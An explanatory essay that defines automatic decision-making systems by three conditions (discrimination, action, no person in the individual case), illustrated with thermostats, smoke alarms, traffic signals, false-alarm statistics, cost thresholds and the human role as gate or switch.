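# What counts as an automatic decision-making system: discrimination, action and the absence of human participation

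## Three simple devices and a working definition

An automatic decision-making system is a device or program that tells situations apart and acts on the difference, with no person taking part in the individual case. Examples include a living-room thermostat and software that rejects a loan application seconds after it is sent. Companies and public authorities use such systems in credit, hiring, welfare, immigration and policing, and the law in many countries gives people particular rights when a machine alone makes a decision about them. It therefore matters what the category includes. A definition should help settle whether a smoke alarm belongs in it, and whether a program does if a clerk has to sign its output. Household and street devices are a good place to begin because they have few parts and each part's function is clear.

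### How the devices work

An older mechanical room thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as the room warms or cools, and at a certain bend it closes or opens an electrical contact. The strip is the sensor, the rule is a comparison with the temperature on the dial, and the output is current to the furnace or no current. In practice the two switching points lie a little apart, which keeps the furnace from turning on and off in quick succession. With the dial at 20 °C, a thermostat might start the furnace at 19.5 °C and stop it at 20.5 °C. Between those temperatures the furnace stays on or off as it was, so the output depends on whether the furnace was already running as well as on the temperature.

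A smoke alarm works in much the same way but measures a different quantity. In the photoelectric type, a small lamp shines across a dark chamber, and a light sensor sits to one side, out of the beam. Smoke scatters some of the light onto the sensor, and when the sensor's signal passes a threshold that the manufacturer chose, the circuit sounds a horn. The rule has only this one threshold, and there is no dial to change it. The alarm distinguishes air thick with particles from clear air, so burnt toast will set it off even when there is no fire. Its only output is sound, which does nothing to the fire, so somebody has to hear it and get out.

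Traffic signals come in two main forms. A fixed-time signal runs through green, amber and red on a set schedule, regardless of traffic. A vehicle-actuated signal has a sensor, often a loop of wire under the asphalt whose electrical properties change when a large piece of metal sits above it. The controller, a roadside box whose output is the pattern of lit lamps, registers the waiting car as a request. Its rule is roughly to hold the current green for a minimum time, extend it by a few seconds for each further car that arrives, and end it when a gap in the traffic appears or a maximum time runs out.

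### Closing the loop

Except for the fixed-time signal, which reads only a clock, each of these devices takes a reading, applies a rule to it and produces an output. Thompson (1985), an artificial intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, calls this arrangement a sense-determine-act loop in a short conference paper, *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*. The loop is complete when the output changes what the sensor reads next. Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes this process for a temperature controller. The controller compares a reference value, set by a person, with a feedback value representing the actual temperature, and drives the heating equipment according to the difference. The heat then changes the feedback value, and the controller compares the two values again. A vehicle-actuated signal also completes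 the loop, since a green light clears the queue that triggered it. A smoke alarm completes the loop only if a person deals with the smoke.

Thompson expected that, in the near term, automatic decision-making systems would arise when engineers closed a loop that still had a human link in it. His examples were the control of nuclear reactors, experimental systems for diagnosing and treating disease, and the command of nuclear weapons. A simpler example is a boiler whose operator reads a pressure gauge and turns a valve. If the gauge is wired to the valve through a switch that trips at a fixed pressure, the operator is no longer needed. The gauge still senses and the valve still acts, but a rule that somebody had to write down beforehand has replaced the operator's judgement. Thompson also looked further ahead, to tasks that nobody had yet mechanised, from driving buses to administering justice.

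### The three conditions

The working definition identifies the closed loop by three conditions. The system *discriminates*, which means it tells situations apart so that it can respond to them differently. It *acts*, which means it produces an output that takes effect without further human judgement. And no person takes part in the *individual case*, which is one occasion on which the system reads a situation and responds. The engineer who designed a thermostat, the tenant who set it and the landlord who later checks the heating bill take no part in the individual case. Similarly, under Electropedia's entry for *degree of automation* (2013), a system still counts as fully automatic if people switch it on and off, as long as all its other functions are automatic.

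This working definition draws on several authors, but its wording is not taken from any of them. Thompson applies the phrase "automatic decision-making system" to the thermostat without defining it. He describes a contact that opens or closes as a function of room temperature, which covers discrimination and action. He adds that the thermostat is "long since empowered", and by empowerment he means authorising a person or a machine to decide and act unsupervised. The same elements appear in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article for general readers that he wrote with a group called Computing and Social Responsibility. In that article, a system's specification describes situations and the action each requires, and a system fails when its terms for "discriminating between different situations" prove inadequate. The article treats human supervision separately. Thompson does not put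 the three conditions together, though a reader can do so from these texts.

The closest thing to a joint statement comes from German engineering. DIN, the German standards body, lists its standard 19233 as a vocabulary of the *Automat* and of automation. Josler's *Industrieautomation*, a lecture course for engineers, gives the standard's definition of an *Automat* as an artificial system that works by itself and forms its outputs from its inputs and internal states. Either set decision rules determine its behaviour step by step, or fixed relationships determine it continuously over time. The thermostat shows why the definition needs internal states, since its output at 20 °C depends on whether the furnace is already running.

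DIN 19233 has perhaps the best claim to having put the elements in one place, but its wording requires less than the working definition does. It accepts any output, so a pocket calculator arguably qualifies, although the number on its display has no effect until somebody uses it. A rule that forms outputs from inputs also doesn't have to treat any two situations differently. The standard's authority is now uncertain as well, because DIN (1998) issued a pre-standard under the same number, on automation with process computers, and has since withdrawn it. IALA's *Automatic control*, an entry from the 1970–1989 edition of a dictionary for people who run lighthouses and buoys, also comes close. It describes a self-acting system as carrying out operations "under predetermined conditions", which leaves open whether the system has to detect those conditions itself.

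In the working definition, "discrimination" has the engineer's sense of telling things apart and implies no wrongdoing. In law and ordinary speech, it more often means treating groups unfairly. A program that sorts loan applications has to discriminate in the engineer's sense to be useful. Whether it also treats a group unfairly depends on which features it sorts by and who loses as a result.

### Automatic, automated, autonomous

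Writers use *automatic*, *automated* and *autonomous* loosely, sometimes to mark unrelated differences. In a think-tank paper, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) use thermostats to illustrate a common usage that ranks machines by complexity. A mechanical thermostat, like a toaster or a landmine, is *automatic* because it gives a simple mechanical response to its surroundings. A programmable thermostat is *automated* because it follows more complex rules. A learning thermostat, which works out a schedule from the household's habits, is *autonomous* in the narrow sense that some people reserve for machines whose behaviour nobody could directly predict by inspecting the code. Scharre and Horowitz concede that there are no clear boundaries between these grades.

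They also offer a much broader meaning of autonomy, the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input, which makes the mechanical thermostat autonomous too. The two meanings are compatible because the narrower one concerns how complicated the machine is, while the broader one concerns what is left for a person to do. As Scharre and Horowitz point out, these vary independently, and both are independent of the task. A toaster and a landmine perform very different tasks, but their switches are equally simple and both run without human intervention once somebody has set them going.

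Rakow (2023) draws the line differently in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. In her account, an automatic system follows rules that an engineer gave it, while an autonomous system chooses the most promising action according to its beliefs, that is, its internal model of the world. Her example is a car that must decide whether to turn in front of another car. It expects red cars to be hasty and blue ones slow, but its colour sensor swaps red and blue, so it chooses badly when it acts on its beliefs. An engineer who knows about the fault can add a rule that swaps the actions too. The car then does better, even though the rule makes no sense given the car's beliefs. An autonomous system is therefore not necessarily better than an automatic one. Rakow argues for autonomy because a system with a sound model can cope with new situations, whereas a rule-bound system may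 meet one for which it has no rule.

Lawyers mostly write "automated", and complexity matters little to them. The European Union's data protection law, for example, has special provisions for decisions based solely on automated processing, so it matters whether a person took part, and laws differ on how much participation is enough. The working definition uses "automatic" in a similar sense, but is even closer to the IEC's usage. Electropedia's entry for *automatic operation* (2013) requires the control equipment to perform all its functions "without action of a human operator". A bimetal strip and a learning thermostat both meet this requirement, and Rakow's car would too, with or without the rule, provided nobody is driving.

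### Why anyone asked

Two developments of the 1970s and 1980s started a debate that thermostats alone would hardly have prompted. One was the expert system, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. Thompson's article mentions one in commercial use that helped to locate mineral deposits, and another in preparation to help people in Britain find out which welfare benefits they could claim. The philosopher James Moor had already asked in 1979 what it would mean for a computer to decide something.

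The other development was missile warning. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country fires its own missiles as soon as it detects that the other side has fired. By the time of Thompson's article, both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had missiles in Europe within eight minutes' flight of their targets, and supporters of the policy argued that only computers could judge an attack in the time available. But warnings could be wrong. On 5 October 1960, a radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack on the United States after its radar picked up echoes from the moon. The officer in command had the warning checked, and it took some 15 to 20 minutes to establish that it was false, about twice as long as a European commander would later have had.

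Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* counts several more false warnings between November 1979 and June 1980, one of them after a technician had put a training tape into a computer. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, objected in Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*: "I don't think the fate of the world should depend on computers." Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, asked more broadly how far society should depend on computer decision making, with nuclear command as the most pressing case. Thompson argued that nobody could test such a system well enough to let it act alone.

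Discussion has since shifted from missiles to decisions about people. Thompson (2000), in *Computational Systems, Responsibility and Moral Sensibility*, imagined a village health worker who follows a medical program's recommendations, perhaps without understanding them, and asked who would be responsible for a death. Real cases are now common. Canada's immigration service has automated some of its officials' tasks since 2014. Australia's welfare agency wrongly claimed debts from many people through an automated scheme known as Robodebt. In March 2026 Britain's data protection regulator, after engaging with more than 30 employers, concluded that most did not recognise that they were making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards.

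Only the thermostat clearly meets all three conditions. The doubts about the other two devices mostly concern action, because an alarm that only makes a noise leaves the response to whoever hears it, and a red light does not physically stop cars.

| Device | Discriminates between situations | Acts, with no further judgement needed | No person in the individual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room thermostat | Yes: room below or above the set temperature | Yes: the furnace starts or stops | Yes: the tenant sets the dial beforehand |
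| Smoke alarm | Yes: smoky or clear air | Doubtful if it only sounds a horn; yes if it also releases fire doors | Yes up to the horn; doubtful if the escape counts as part of the case |
| Traffic signal | Yes if vehicle-actuated; doubtful if it only follows a clock | Doubtful: the lamps change, but drivers have to obey them | Yes, unless a police officer takes over the junction |

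## Discrimination: how a device tells situations apart

### A map from readings to responses

The rule in a simple device is a function f from the set R of readings that the sensor can produce to the set A of responses that the device can make. It assigns one response f(r) to each reading r, and so groups readings that get the same response into a class. A smoke alarm has two classes, one on each side of its threshold. A reading just above the threshold and a reading far above it both trigger the horn, so someone who hears it cannot tell which reading triggered it.

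The device discriminates if f sorts readings into at least two classes. If every reading gets the same response, the device does not discriminate, however good its sensor is. A smoke alarm with its battery removed stays silent in both clean air and thick smoke, so it no longer discriminates.

Designers often want a device to put different readings in one class. In an example from Rakow, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing has to slow down for people who want to cross, regardless of their number or the colour of their shirts. If the car can also take a detour, the number matters, because a large group needs longer to cross. Adding a response to A can therefore require finer classes of readings.

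The sensor also groups situations. If a situation s produces the reading g(s), and the rule f maps readings to responses, the response is f(g(s)). Two situations with the same reading therefore get the same response whatever the rule is, and the device can tell them apart only with a different or additional measurement.

### The thermostat's memory

The response of a thermostat with a gap between its switching points depends on its past as well as the current reading. With those points at 19.5 and 20.5 °C, as in the earlier example, the furnace can be either on or off at 20.0 °C. A function f(r) of the reading alone cannot describe this, because it has only one value for each reading. The rule needs a second input, m, for what the device has stored about the past, so the response becomes f(r, m). In a thermostat, m only has to record whether the furnace is running.

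| Reading | If the furnace is off | If the furnace is on |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 °C or below | Turn it on | Leave it on |
| Between 19.5 and 20.5 °C | Leave it off | Leave it on |
| 20.5 °C or above | Leave it off | Turn it off |

If the room goes from 19.4 to 20.0 to 20.6 °C and back to 20.0 °C, the furnace is on for the first two readings and off for the last two. Both the second and fourth readings are 20.0 °C, but the room was warming at the second and cooling at the fourth.

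Computer scientists use the term finite automaton for a device with a fixed, finite number of internal states and a table like this one. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses the thermostat as a particularly simple example, with two states ("too cold" and "OK") and two outputs (furnace on and furnace off). His thermostat compares the temperature with a single setting, so the current reading determines the state and the memory adds nothing. If there is a gap between two switching points, a reading inside the gap doesn't determine the state, and the device has to store one bit to record which switching point the room reached last.

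When a device has memory, the test for discrimination has to compare histories of readings as well as single readings. A device passes if two different histories can lead to different responses. The thermostat passes easily, but traffic signals are harder to judge.

### Traffic signals

The US Federal Highway Administration's 2008 *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, which a newer manual has since replaced, explains vehicle-actuated control through three main settings: the minimum green, the passage time and the maximum green. Suppose these are 10, 3 and 40 seconds, plausible values for a minor main road, and a car is already waiting on the side street when the main road's light turns green.

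The light stays green for the first 10 seconds whatever the detector registers. A timer starts whenever a car leaves the detector, and the next car resets it. After the first 10 seconds, if the timer reaches the 3-second passage time, the green ends, which engineers call a gap-out. If cars keep coming close together, the green ends at 40 seconds anyway, which they call a max-out. The 40-second limit starts to run only when someone is waiting on a conflicting approach, and until then the main road can keep its green. The controller's response to the main road's traffic therefore also depends on the side street.

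Some controllers also shorten the permitted gap as the green continues. On a road where most drivers travel at up to 35 miles per hour, with a detector 6 feet long, FHWA's tables allow the passage time to start at 3.4 seconds and fall to 1.4 seconds while someone waits elsewhere. A gap of 2.5 seconds would therefore extend the green early on but end it later. To do this, the controller stores a running time, which is more than the on or off state that the thermostat stores.

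Adaptive signals also revise their own settings in response to traffic. The FHWA manual describes a modest version, in which the controller raises the maximum green, up to a limit, after several greens in a row have run to the maximum, and can lower it again after several gap-outs. Fully adaptive systems recalculate timings from measured traffic, often for a whole group of junctions. The second edition of TRB's *Signal Timing Manual* treats them as an advanced topic. Formally, an adaptive system can still have one fixed rule f(r, m), with the adjustable settings stored in m. It differs from an ordinary actuated signal in how much of the past can influence the next green.

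A fixed-time signal reads only a clock, so one can argue that it doesn't discriminate at all. It gives a queue of forty cars and an empty road equally long reds, and FHWA notes that fixed timing cannot compensate for unplanned fluctuations in traffic. The signal's lamps do change, but so do flashing Christmas lights, and nobody thinks those tell situations apart.

A pre-timed traffic signal arguably does tell situations apart, because its clock is an instrument and the time of day is a fact about the world, just as the temperature is. According to FHWA's overview of signal design, most pre-timed signals hold several timing plans for different periods of the day. A signal that gives the main road a longer green at 8 a.m. than at 3 a.m. puts those times in different classes. The time also carries some information about traffic, because engineers prefer fixed timing where volumes follow a regular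 daily or weekly pattern.

The better answer depends on how many plans the signal has. A signal that repeats a single plan fails the condition, because its lamps depend only on its position in its own cycle and nothing outside the signal affects them. A signal with separate plans for rush hour and night meets the condition, but it distinguishes only times of day, so on a public holiday it may well run the rush-hour plan for an empty road.

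The same equipment can fall on either side of this line. Modern American controllers are built for actuated operation, but an engineer can get fixed timing by switching on a setting called maximum recall for every approach. The controller then behaves as if a car were always waiting and gives each approach its maximum green, whatever the detectors register. A failed detector can have a similar effect. It normally signals a waiting car all the time, so its approach gets the maximum green in every cycle in which another car is waiting. Britain's Department for Transport treats actuation as the norm for portable signals. Its guidance allows other modes only to relieve short-term difficulties, unless the traffic authority agrees otherwise in writing.

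### Misses and false alarms

A device that tells situations apart can still misclassify some of them. A smoke alarm's error is a miss if it stays silent during a fire, and a false alarm if it sounds without a dangerous fire. If someone recorded the strongest signal in an alarm's chamber each day, it would be close to zero on most days, higher on days when someone fried bacon, and usually higher still on the rare day of a fire. But the ranges for cooking and fire overlap, because a small smouldering fire can put fewer particles into the chamber than a badly burnt pan.

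Wherever the manufacturer places the threshold in the overlap, some fires will fall below it and some cooking will fall above it. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses, and a lower one does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the manufacturer needs a measurement whose ranges for fires and cooking overlap less.

These two error rates do not tell a householder how likely it is that a sounding alarm means fire. That also depends on how common fires are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a home has a fire on 1 day in 10,000, that the alarm detects 95% of fires, and that it gives a false alarm on 0.5% of the days without one. Bayes' rule, which combines the error rates with the frequency of fires, gives:

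P(fire | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.019

About 1.9% of alarms signal a real fire. In a million days there are 100 fires, and the alarm detects 95 of them. On the other 999,900 days, it gives about 5,000 false alarms, so only 95 of about 5,095 alarms are real.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help. If it caught every fire and gave as many false alarms as before, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to 2.0%. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector that catches 95% of fires could give a false alarm on at most about one day in 10,500.

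The alarm is still informative. When it sounds, the probability of fire rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 54, which is ample reason to check. When it stays silent, the probability falls to about 1 in 200,000. The next table keeps the same frequency of fires and uses error rates that are also invented to show what might happen if the manufacturer moved the threshold.

| Threshold | Fires detected | Days with a false alarm | Share of alarms that mean fire |
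|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Medium | 95% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 7.4% |

Even at the high threshold, more than nine in ten alarms are false, and the alarm now misses one fire in five. The best row depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed fire.

Official statistics from Poland show a similar imbalance on a national scale. *Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems*, a study of building alarm systems, cites 2021 figures in which such systems accounted for 42.7% of all false fire alarms but only 1.3% of real ones. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't show what share of the systems' own alarms were real. The 1.3% may also be low partly because many fires break out in places without an automatic system.

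### How often real smoke alarms go off by mistake

Most measurements of false alarms compare two kinds of household detector, photoelectric and ionisation. The photoelectric alarm responds to scattered light. The ionisation alarm contains a tiny amount of radioactive americium, whose radiation knocks electrons off atoms in the air so that a small current flows between two charged plates. Particles that drift between the plates attach to the charged atoms and neutralise them, which reduces the current, and a large enough drop sounds the horn.

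In *Smoke Alarms*, a pilot study by staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, Lee and Pineda (2010) installed both kinds in eight homes for about 30 days each and in a ninth for longer. They also tested dual-sensor alarms, which contain both sensors. They disconnected the horns and recorded the alarm signals electronically while the residents kept a cooking diary. No dangerous fire occurred, so every activation was a nuisance alarm. The table gives the share of cooking events that set off each kind of alarm in the first eight homes, with the share for all nine in brackets.

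| Distance from the cooker | Ionisation | Photoelectric | Dual-sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet | 8.5% (8.7%) | 2.0% (3.0%) | 8.5% (11.3%) |
| 10 feet | 4.0% (4.9%) | 1.2% (6.0%) | 7.3% (8.7%) |
| 20 feet | 1.2% (1.1%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 0.4% (1.1%) |

Near the cooker, photoelectric alarms did better in the first eight homes, but the ninth home produced 25 of the 28 photoelectric activations at 10 feet. In a study this small, one household's cooking and kitchen layout can evidently outweigh the difference between sensors. All nine homes also belonged to Commission employees or their acquaintances. Distance made a clearer difference, and at 20 feet all three kinds gave few nuisance alarms.

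The figures also give a rough check on the invented rate of 0.5% of days. The first eight homes provided about 240 days of recording. The photoelectric alarms at 20 feet went off twice, or on somewhat under 1% of days, and the ionisation alarms at 5 feet went off 21 times, or on about 9%. Those counts cover only cooking, so the invented rate is, if anything, too low.

The make of alarm also mattered. In the ninth home, Lee and Pineda put alarms from two manufacturers side by side. At 3 feet from the cooker, one maker's dual-sensor alarm went off 3 times and the other's 49 times during the same 111 cooking events. Two products sold for the same purpose evidently differed widely in how they distinguished smoke from clear air.

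Larger field studies also found that ionisation alarms give more trouble in kitchens. *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* followed up 104 households after six months. As Lee and Pineda summarise it, 92% of the homes with ionisation alarms had nuisance alarms, compared with 11% of those with photoelectric ones. The homes were small, with the alarms 10 to 15 feet from the stove or heater. Residents had disconnected 19% of the ionisation alarms and 4% of the photoelectric ones. In a randomised trial in Washington State, *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (2008), 20% of the ionisation alarms and 5% of the photoelectric ones no longer worked after nine months, mostly because the battery was missing or disconnected. People who had disabled an alarm most often blamed cooking.

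False alarms can thus lead a resident to take out the battery, and the device then fails to discriminate at all because it stays silent whether or not there is smoke. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*, which monitored a large rollout in Cape Town, found that nuisance alarms became more frequent, people grew used to ignoring them, and many households took the devices down. In the United States, according to Lee and Pineda, smoke alarms were not working or had been disabled in 46% of reported home fires between 2000 and 2004.

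This doesn't make photoelectric alarms better overall, because the comparison must also count missed fires. A device that never sounded would have no false alarms. Ionisation alarms tend to respond sooner to flaming fires, and photoelectric alarms to smouldering ones. *Performance of Home Smoke Alarms*, a study by the US government's measurement institute, NIST, used laboratory tests and full-scale fires in two residential buildings, and found that either kind consistently gave people time to escape from most home fires.

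### Particles instead of fire

Cooking sets off both kinds of household alarm because they detect particles in the air, not fire itself. The particles are a stand-in, a quantity that usually accompanies the thing of interest and is cheaper or easier to detect. Smoke is usually defined to include gases as well as particles, but *Chemical Sensor Systems and Associated Algorithms for Fire Detection*, a review of the field, explains that smoke detectors respond only to the particles.

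Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded Spatial–Temporal Convolutional Neural Network Based on Scattered Light Signals*, point out that the light scattered in a photoelectric smoke detector depends on the particles' size, shape and refractive index as well as their number. Designers usually treat the light as a measure of concentration alone. As a result, a dense enough cloud of cooking fumes reaches the threshold without any fire. Equally dense smoke from two fires can also scatter different amounts of light, so a detector with a fixed threshold may respond promptly to one fire and late to the other.

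In this case, g(s) is the same for two different situations. If frying pork and smouldering wood scatter the same amount of light, the manufacturer can only set the alarm's threshold so that the horn sounds for both or for neither.

The other devices also rely on indirect measurements. A thermostat measures the temperature at one spot on the wall, so direct sun on that spot can leave the rest of the room cold. A loop in the road detects metal above it but doesn't directly measure the length of a queue. If the only detector is 100 feet before the stop line, four cars can wait between the detector and the line without covering the detector. FHWA therefore recommends a minimum green long enough to clear all four, allowing 3 seconds plus 2 for each car, or 11 seconds in all. Traffic on the side street has to wait that long even when the stretch is empty.

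Engineers can sometimes improve a stand-in by using time. Many signal controllers have a delay setting that makes them ignore a vehicle until it has stood on the loop for a certain number of seconds, so a car that passes over without stopping doesn't count as waiting. The loop's reading at any one moment is the same for a passing car and a waiting one, so the controller needs a short history of readings to tell them apart.

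### Boundaries learned from data

Xu and colleagues applied both remedies, more measurements and a short history, to the smoke alarm. Their detector shines blue and infrared light into the chamber and measures it at three angles, which gives four readings at a time instead of one. The detector keeps the current set and the three before it, so each input to the rule is a grid of 16 numbers. The history helps because wood and cotton smoulder slowly and produce a little white smoke, while burning polyurethane or heptane, a liquid fuel, quickly gives off a lot of black smoke.

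It would be hard to write down by hand which combinations of 16 numbers mean fire, so Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network, a program with many internal numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure adjusts until the program's answers fit labelled examples. They burned the four materials on a test rig and used fumes from frying minced pork, mist from a humidifier and dust as harmless clouds, collecting 38,487 labelled samples in total. They trained the network on 70% of the samples and tested it on the rest, where it identified which of the seven sources was present with an average accuracy of 98.96%. Its parameters take up only 67 kilobytes because it has to fit on the cheap chip of a household detector.

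Like a threshold, the network maps readings to responses and groups readings into classes, but its boundary is learned rather than set by hand. A manufacturer sets a threshold by picking one number, so an engineer can say in advance which readings will sound the horn. For a network, people choose the examples and the labels, and the training procedure sets the boundary between classes. An engineer can run the network on any set of readings to find its answer, but its parameters don't amount to a rule that a person could read.

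A learned boundary also depends on its training examples. The test samples came from the same rig and the same seven sources as the training samples, so 98.96% measures performance on familiar clouds. It is little evidence of how the network would handle burnt toast, cigarette smoke or incense. The network has no class for these and would have to assign them to one of the seven. A hand-set threshold also has trouble with unfamiliar clouds, but its mistakes are easier to foresee because any cloud that scatters enough light will trigger it.

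Even a highly accurate network can give more false alarms than real ones, because fires are rare. Some of its errors may be harmless, such as mistaking burning cotton for burning wood. But suppose it mistook 1 in 100 harmless clouds for a fire, and a household produced one such cloud a day. The alarm would then go off falsely three or four times a year, in a home that might have a fire only once in 27 years.

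## Action: when an output has consequences of its own

Under the working definition, a system acts if its output has a consequence that follows without anyone's further judgement. A false alarm every few months is a nuisance if a smoke detector only rings a bell, but most households would get rid of a detector that also set off sprinklers. The two detectors can use the same sensor and rule and differ only in what happens after the output.

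### One detector, three connections

An installer can connect a smoke detector to a bell, to an automatic call to the fire service or, in some buildings, to a valve that feeds the sprinklers. The detector sorts readings into the same two classes whatever the installer connects, so burnt toast that would ring the bell would also place the call or open the valve.

When the detector rings the bell, it tells people about a possible fire and whoever hears it decides how to respond, but when it opens the valve, it acts on the possible fire by flooding the room, whether or not anyone is there.

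The effect of an automatic call depends on the rules of whoever receives it. London Fire Brigade's *Keeping Communities Safe* (2024) announced that from 29 October 2024 the Brigade would stop answering daytime automatic alarms from most non-residential buildings unless a person also reported a fire. The Brigade's guidance note gives the hours as 7 a.m. to 8.30 p.m. An office detector's call therefore brings no firefighters on its own at 8 p.m., but the same call brings them at 9 p.m. An operator may handle the later call, but the Brigade's policy has already settled the response. The detector's output thus changes from information to action at 8.30 p.m., although the detector itself stays the same.

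### A test for action

One way to draw the line is to say that a system acts if the consequence follows unless someone intervenes, and informs if the consequence follows only when someone chooses it. Moor (1979) drew a similar contrast in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* between computers as tools for "calculation or consultation" and computers as full-fledged decision makers.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw much the same line by looking at the person's role. They call a person a gate if the process cannot produce its decision without that person's contribution, and a switch if the process runs by default but the person can stop or change it. Someone who must approve a computer's suggestion before the computer carries it out is a gate, while someone who has a short time to veto it is a switch. An established scale of automation puts these two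 arrangements on neighbouring levels, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind, because if the person does not respond, the computer does nothing in the first and goes ahead in the second.

*Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making* (Cummings and Bruni, 2009) describes how the Patriot anti-missile system notifies the operator of a target, allows about 15 seconds for a veto, and fires if the operator does nothing. The system has killed three NATO airmen because operators could not establish in that time that the targets were friendly aircraft. If it had required the operator's approval before firing, the same uncertainty would have prevented the launches.

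If a program's output needs a person's signature before it can take effect, the program only informs that person. This is true even when signing is routine, though a clerk who signs whatever appears on the screen may add little judgement.

The test also has to be applied to a specific consequence, since one output can have several. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) describes electronic gates that check a traveller's passport, face or fingerprints, and authorisation to enter. If everything matches, the gate opens, which is an action. If the biometric match fails, an officer checks the traveller, so the gate has not refused entry, but it has delayed the traveller without any person deciding to do so.

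| Output | Consequence in question | Follows unless someone intervenes? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm bell | People leave the building | No: they have to decide to go |
| Signal to a sprinkler valve | Water falls on the room | Yes |
| Suggested driving route | The driver takes it | No |
| Ranking of all job applicants | Some get interviews | No: a manager picks from the list |
| Ranking plus automatic rejection below the top 20 | The others get no interview | Yes |
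| Pre-selected renewal of a subscription | The customer pays again | Yes |
| Refusal of a card payment | The purchase fails | Yes |

### Rankings, defaults and refusals

The two rows on job applicants can describe the same software with the same scores. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) sets out a similar series for a military planning aid, which could list every option in order of priority, show only the top three, or recommend one. The paper treats these as rising degrees of decision automation. By the test, all three versions inform, provided the user can still choose something the screen doesn't show. If the system accepts only the options on the screen, then cutting the list has already excluded the rest. (European law has gone further in at least one case and treated a credit score as capable of being a decision itself.)

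A default acts because its consequence follows when people do nothing. For example, a customer who forgets about a subscription pays for another year. But a default that treats everybody alike does not discriminate, so it fails the working definition.

Refusals are harder to classify, because a device fails to do indefinitely many things. A thermostat does not play music, and nobody would call that an action. It is sensible to count withholding as action only if a different reading would have led the system to provide what it withheld. A card terminal that declines one payment would have accepted another, so it acts. A silent smoke alarm, however, withholds only a warning, which would itself have been information.

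In *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?*, Kalev and Vranjanin give the example of a website that declines all cards issued outside the United States. They argue that the machine merely executes a decision somebody made earlier, and that European rules on automated decisions should not apply. They say the same of a tool that removes job applicants with less than three years' experience. Their argument is about who made the decision. It doesn't change the effect, which is that a customer's payment fails without anyone looking at that card and choosing to refuse it.

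Refusals are also easy to overlook in a company's accounts. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan criticises the cost table supplied with a set of German credit data. The table assigns the bank a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. Elkan points out that the bank lends no money in either case, so its cash flow is the same. A refusal doesn't change the bank's cash flow, but it does leave the applicant without a loan.

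### The red light

If the consequence in question is that traffic stops, a traffic signal only informs drivers, who still have to see the light and brake. A barrier that comes down across the road is different because it blocks cars even if their drivers want to continue.

A red light changes what drivers may lawfully do. A driver who passes one commits an offence in most countries, even on an empty road. The duty to stop begins when the lamp changes, and no official has to judge that this car should wait. This legal consequence follows unless someone intervenes, such as a police officer who waves traffic through. A roadside sign that flashes "queue ahead" creates no comparable duty, even if the same sensor controls it.

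It seems better to accept legal effects and say that the signal acts on drivers' duties while only informing them about when to brake. The duty does come from the statute, and the lamp only supplies the fact on which the statute depends. But a welfare agency's program that ends someone's benefit also relies on rules for its effect. It physically changes only an entry in a database, and the loss of the money depends on rules about what that entry means. If only physical effects counted, the definition would leave out many of the systems that people most want it to cover.

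### How sure a system should be before it acts

Whether an output is worth producing depends on how likely the bad event is and what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of a fire given the reading, C_false the cost of responding when there is no fire, and C_miss the cost of not responding when there is one. If correct choices cost nothing, responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Responding is the cheaper choice when

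p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, Ling and Sheng (2008) derive this threshold for any system that sorts cases into two classes. The usual threshold of 50% is right only when the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

Suppose a false bell does 1 unit of harm, a false sprinkler release does 20, and a missed fire does 200. Ringing the bell is then justified when the probability of fire is above 1/201, or about 0.5%, and releasing the sprinkler when it is above 20/220, or about 9.1%. An alarm that is right 1.9% of the time, like the one in the earlier example, therefore justifies the bell but not the sprinkler. Releasing the sprinkler would do 19.6 units of harm on average (0.981 × 20), compared with 3.8 for leaving it off (0.019 × 200). An automatic call would be worthwhile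 if a false one did less than about 3.8 units of harm.

The simple formula leaves out the water damage in a real fire. Ling and Sheng correct for this by subtracting the damage from the correct response from the damage caused by the mistake. If the sprinkler does 20 units of damage whether or not there is a fire, a miss does only 180 units more damage than a correct release, and the threshold rises to 20/(20 + 180), or 10%.

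More seriously, the calculation assumes that ringing the bell prevents the loss, which is true only if somebody responds. If people respond to a fraction h of real alarms, the bell saves 200h on average when there is a fire, and its threshold becomes 1 / (1 + 200h). If an alarm is right 1.9% of the time, ringing the bell is then justified only if people respond to at least about 26% of real alarms. Residents who have learned to ignore their alarm could easily respond less often than that. The value of an output that only informs people therefore depends on how they respond as well as on the sensor.

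A designer who still wants to connect the sprinkler could require two detectors to agree before the valve opens. If each had the earlier error rates and their errors were independent, the probability of a fire when the valve opened would rise to about 78%. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a pan of burning fat would probably trigger both detectors. Adding a heat sensor would therefore work better than adding a second smoke detector.

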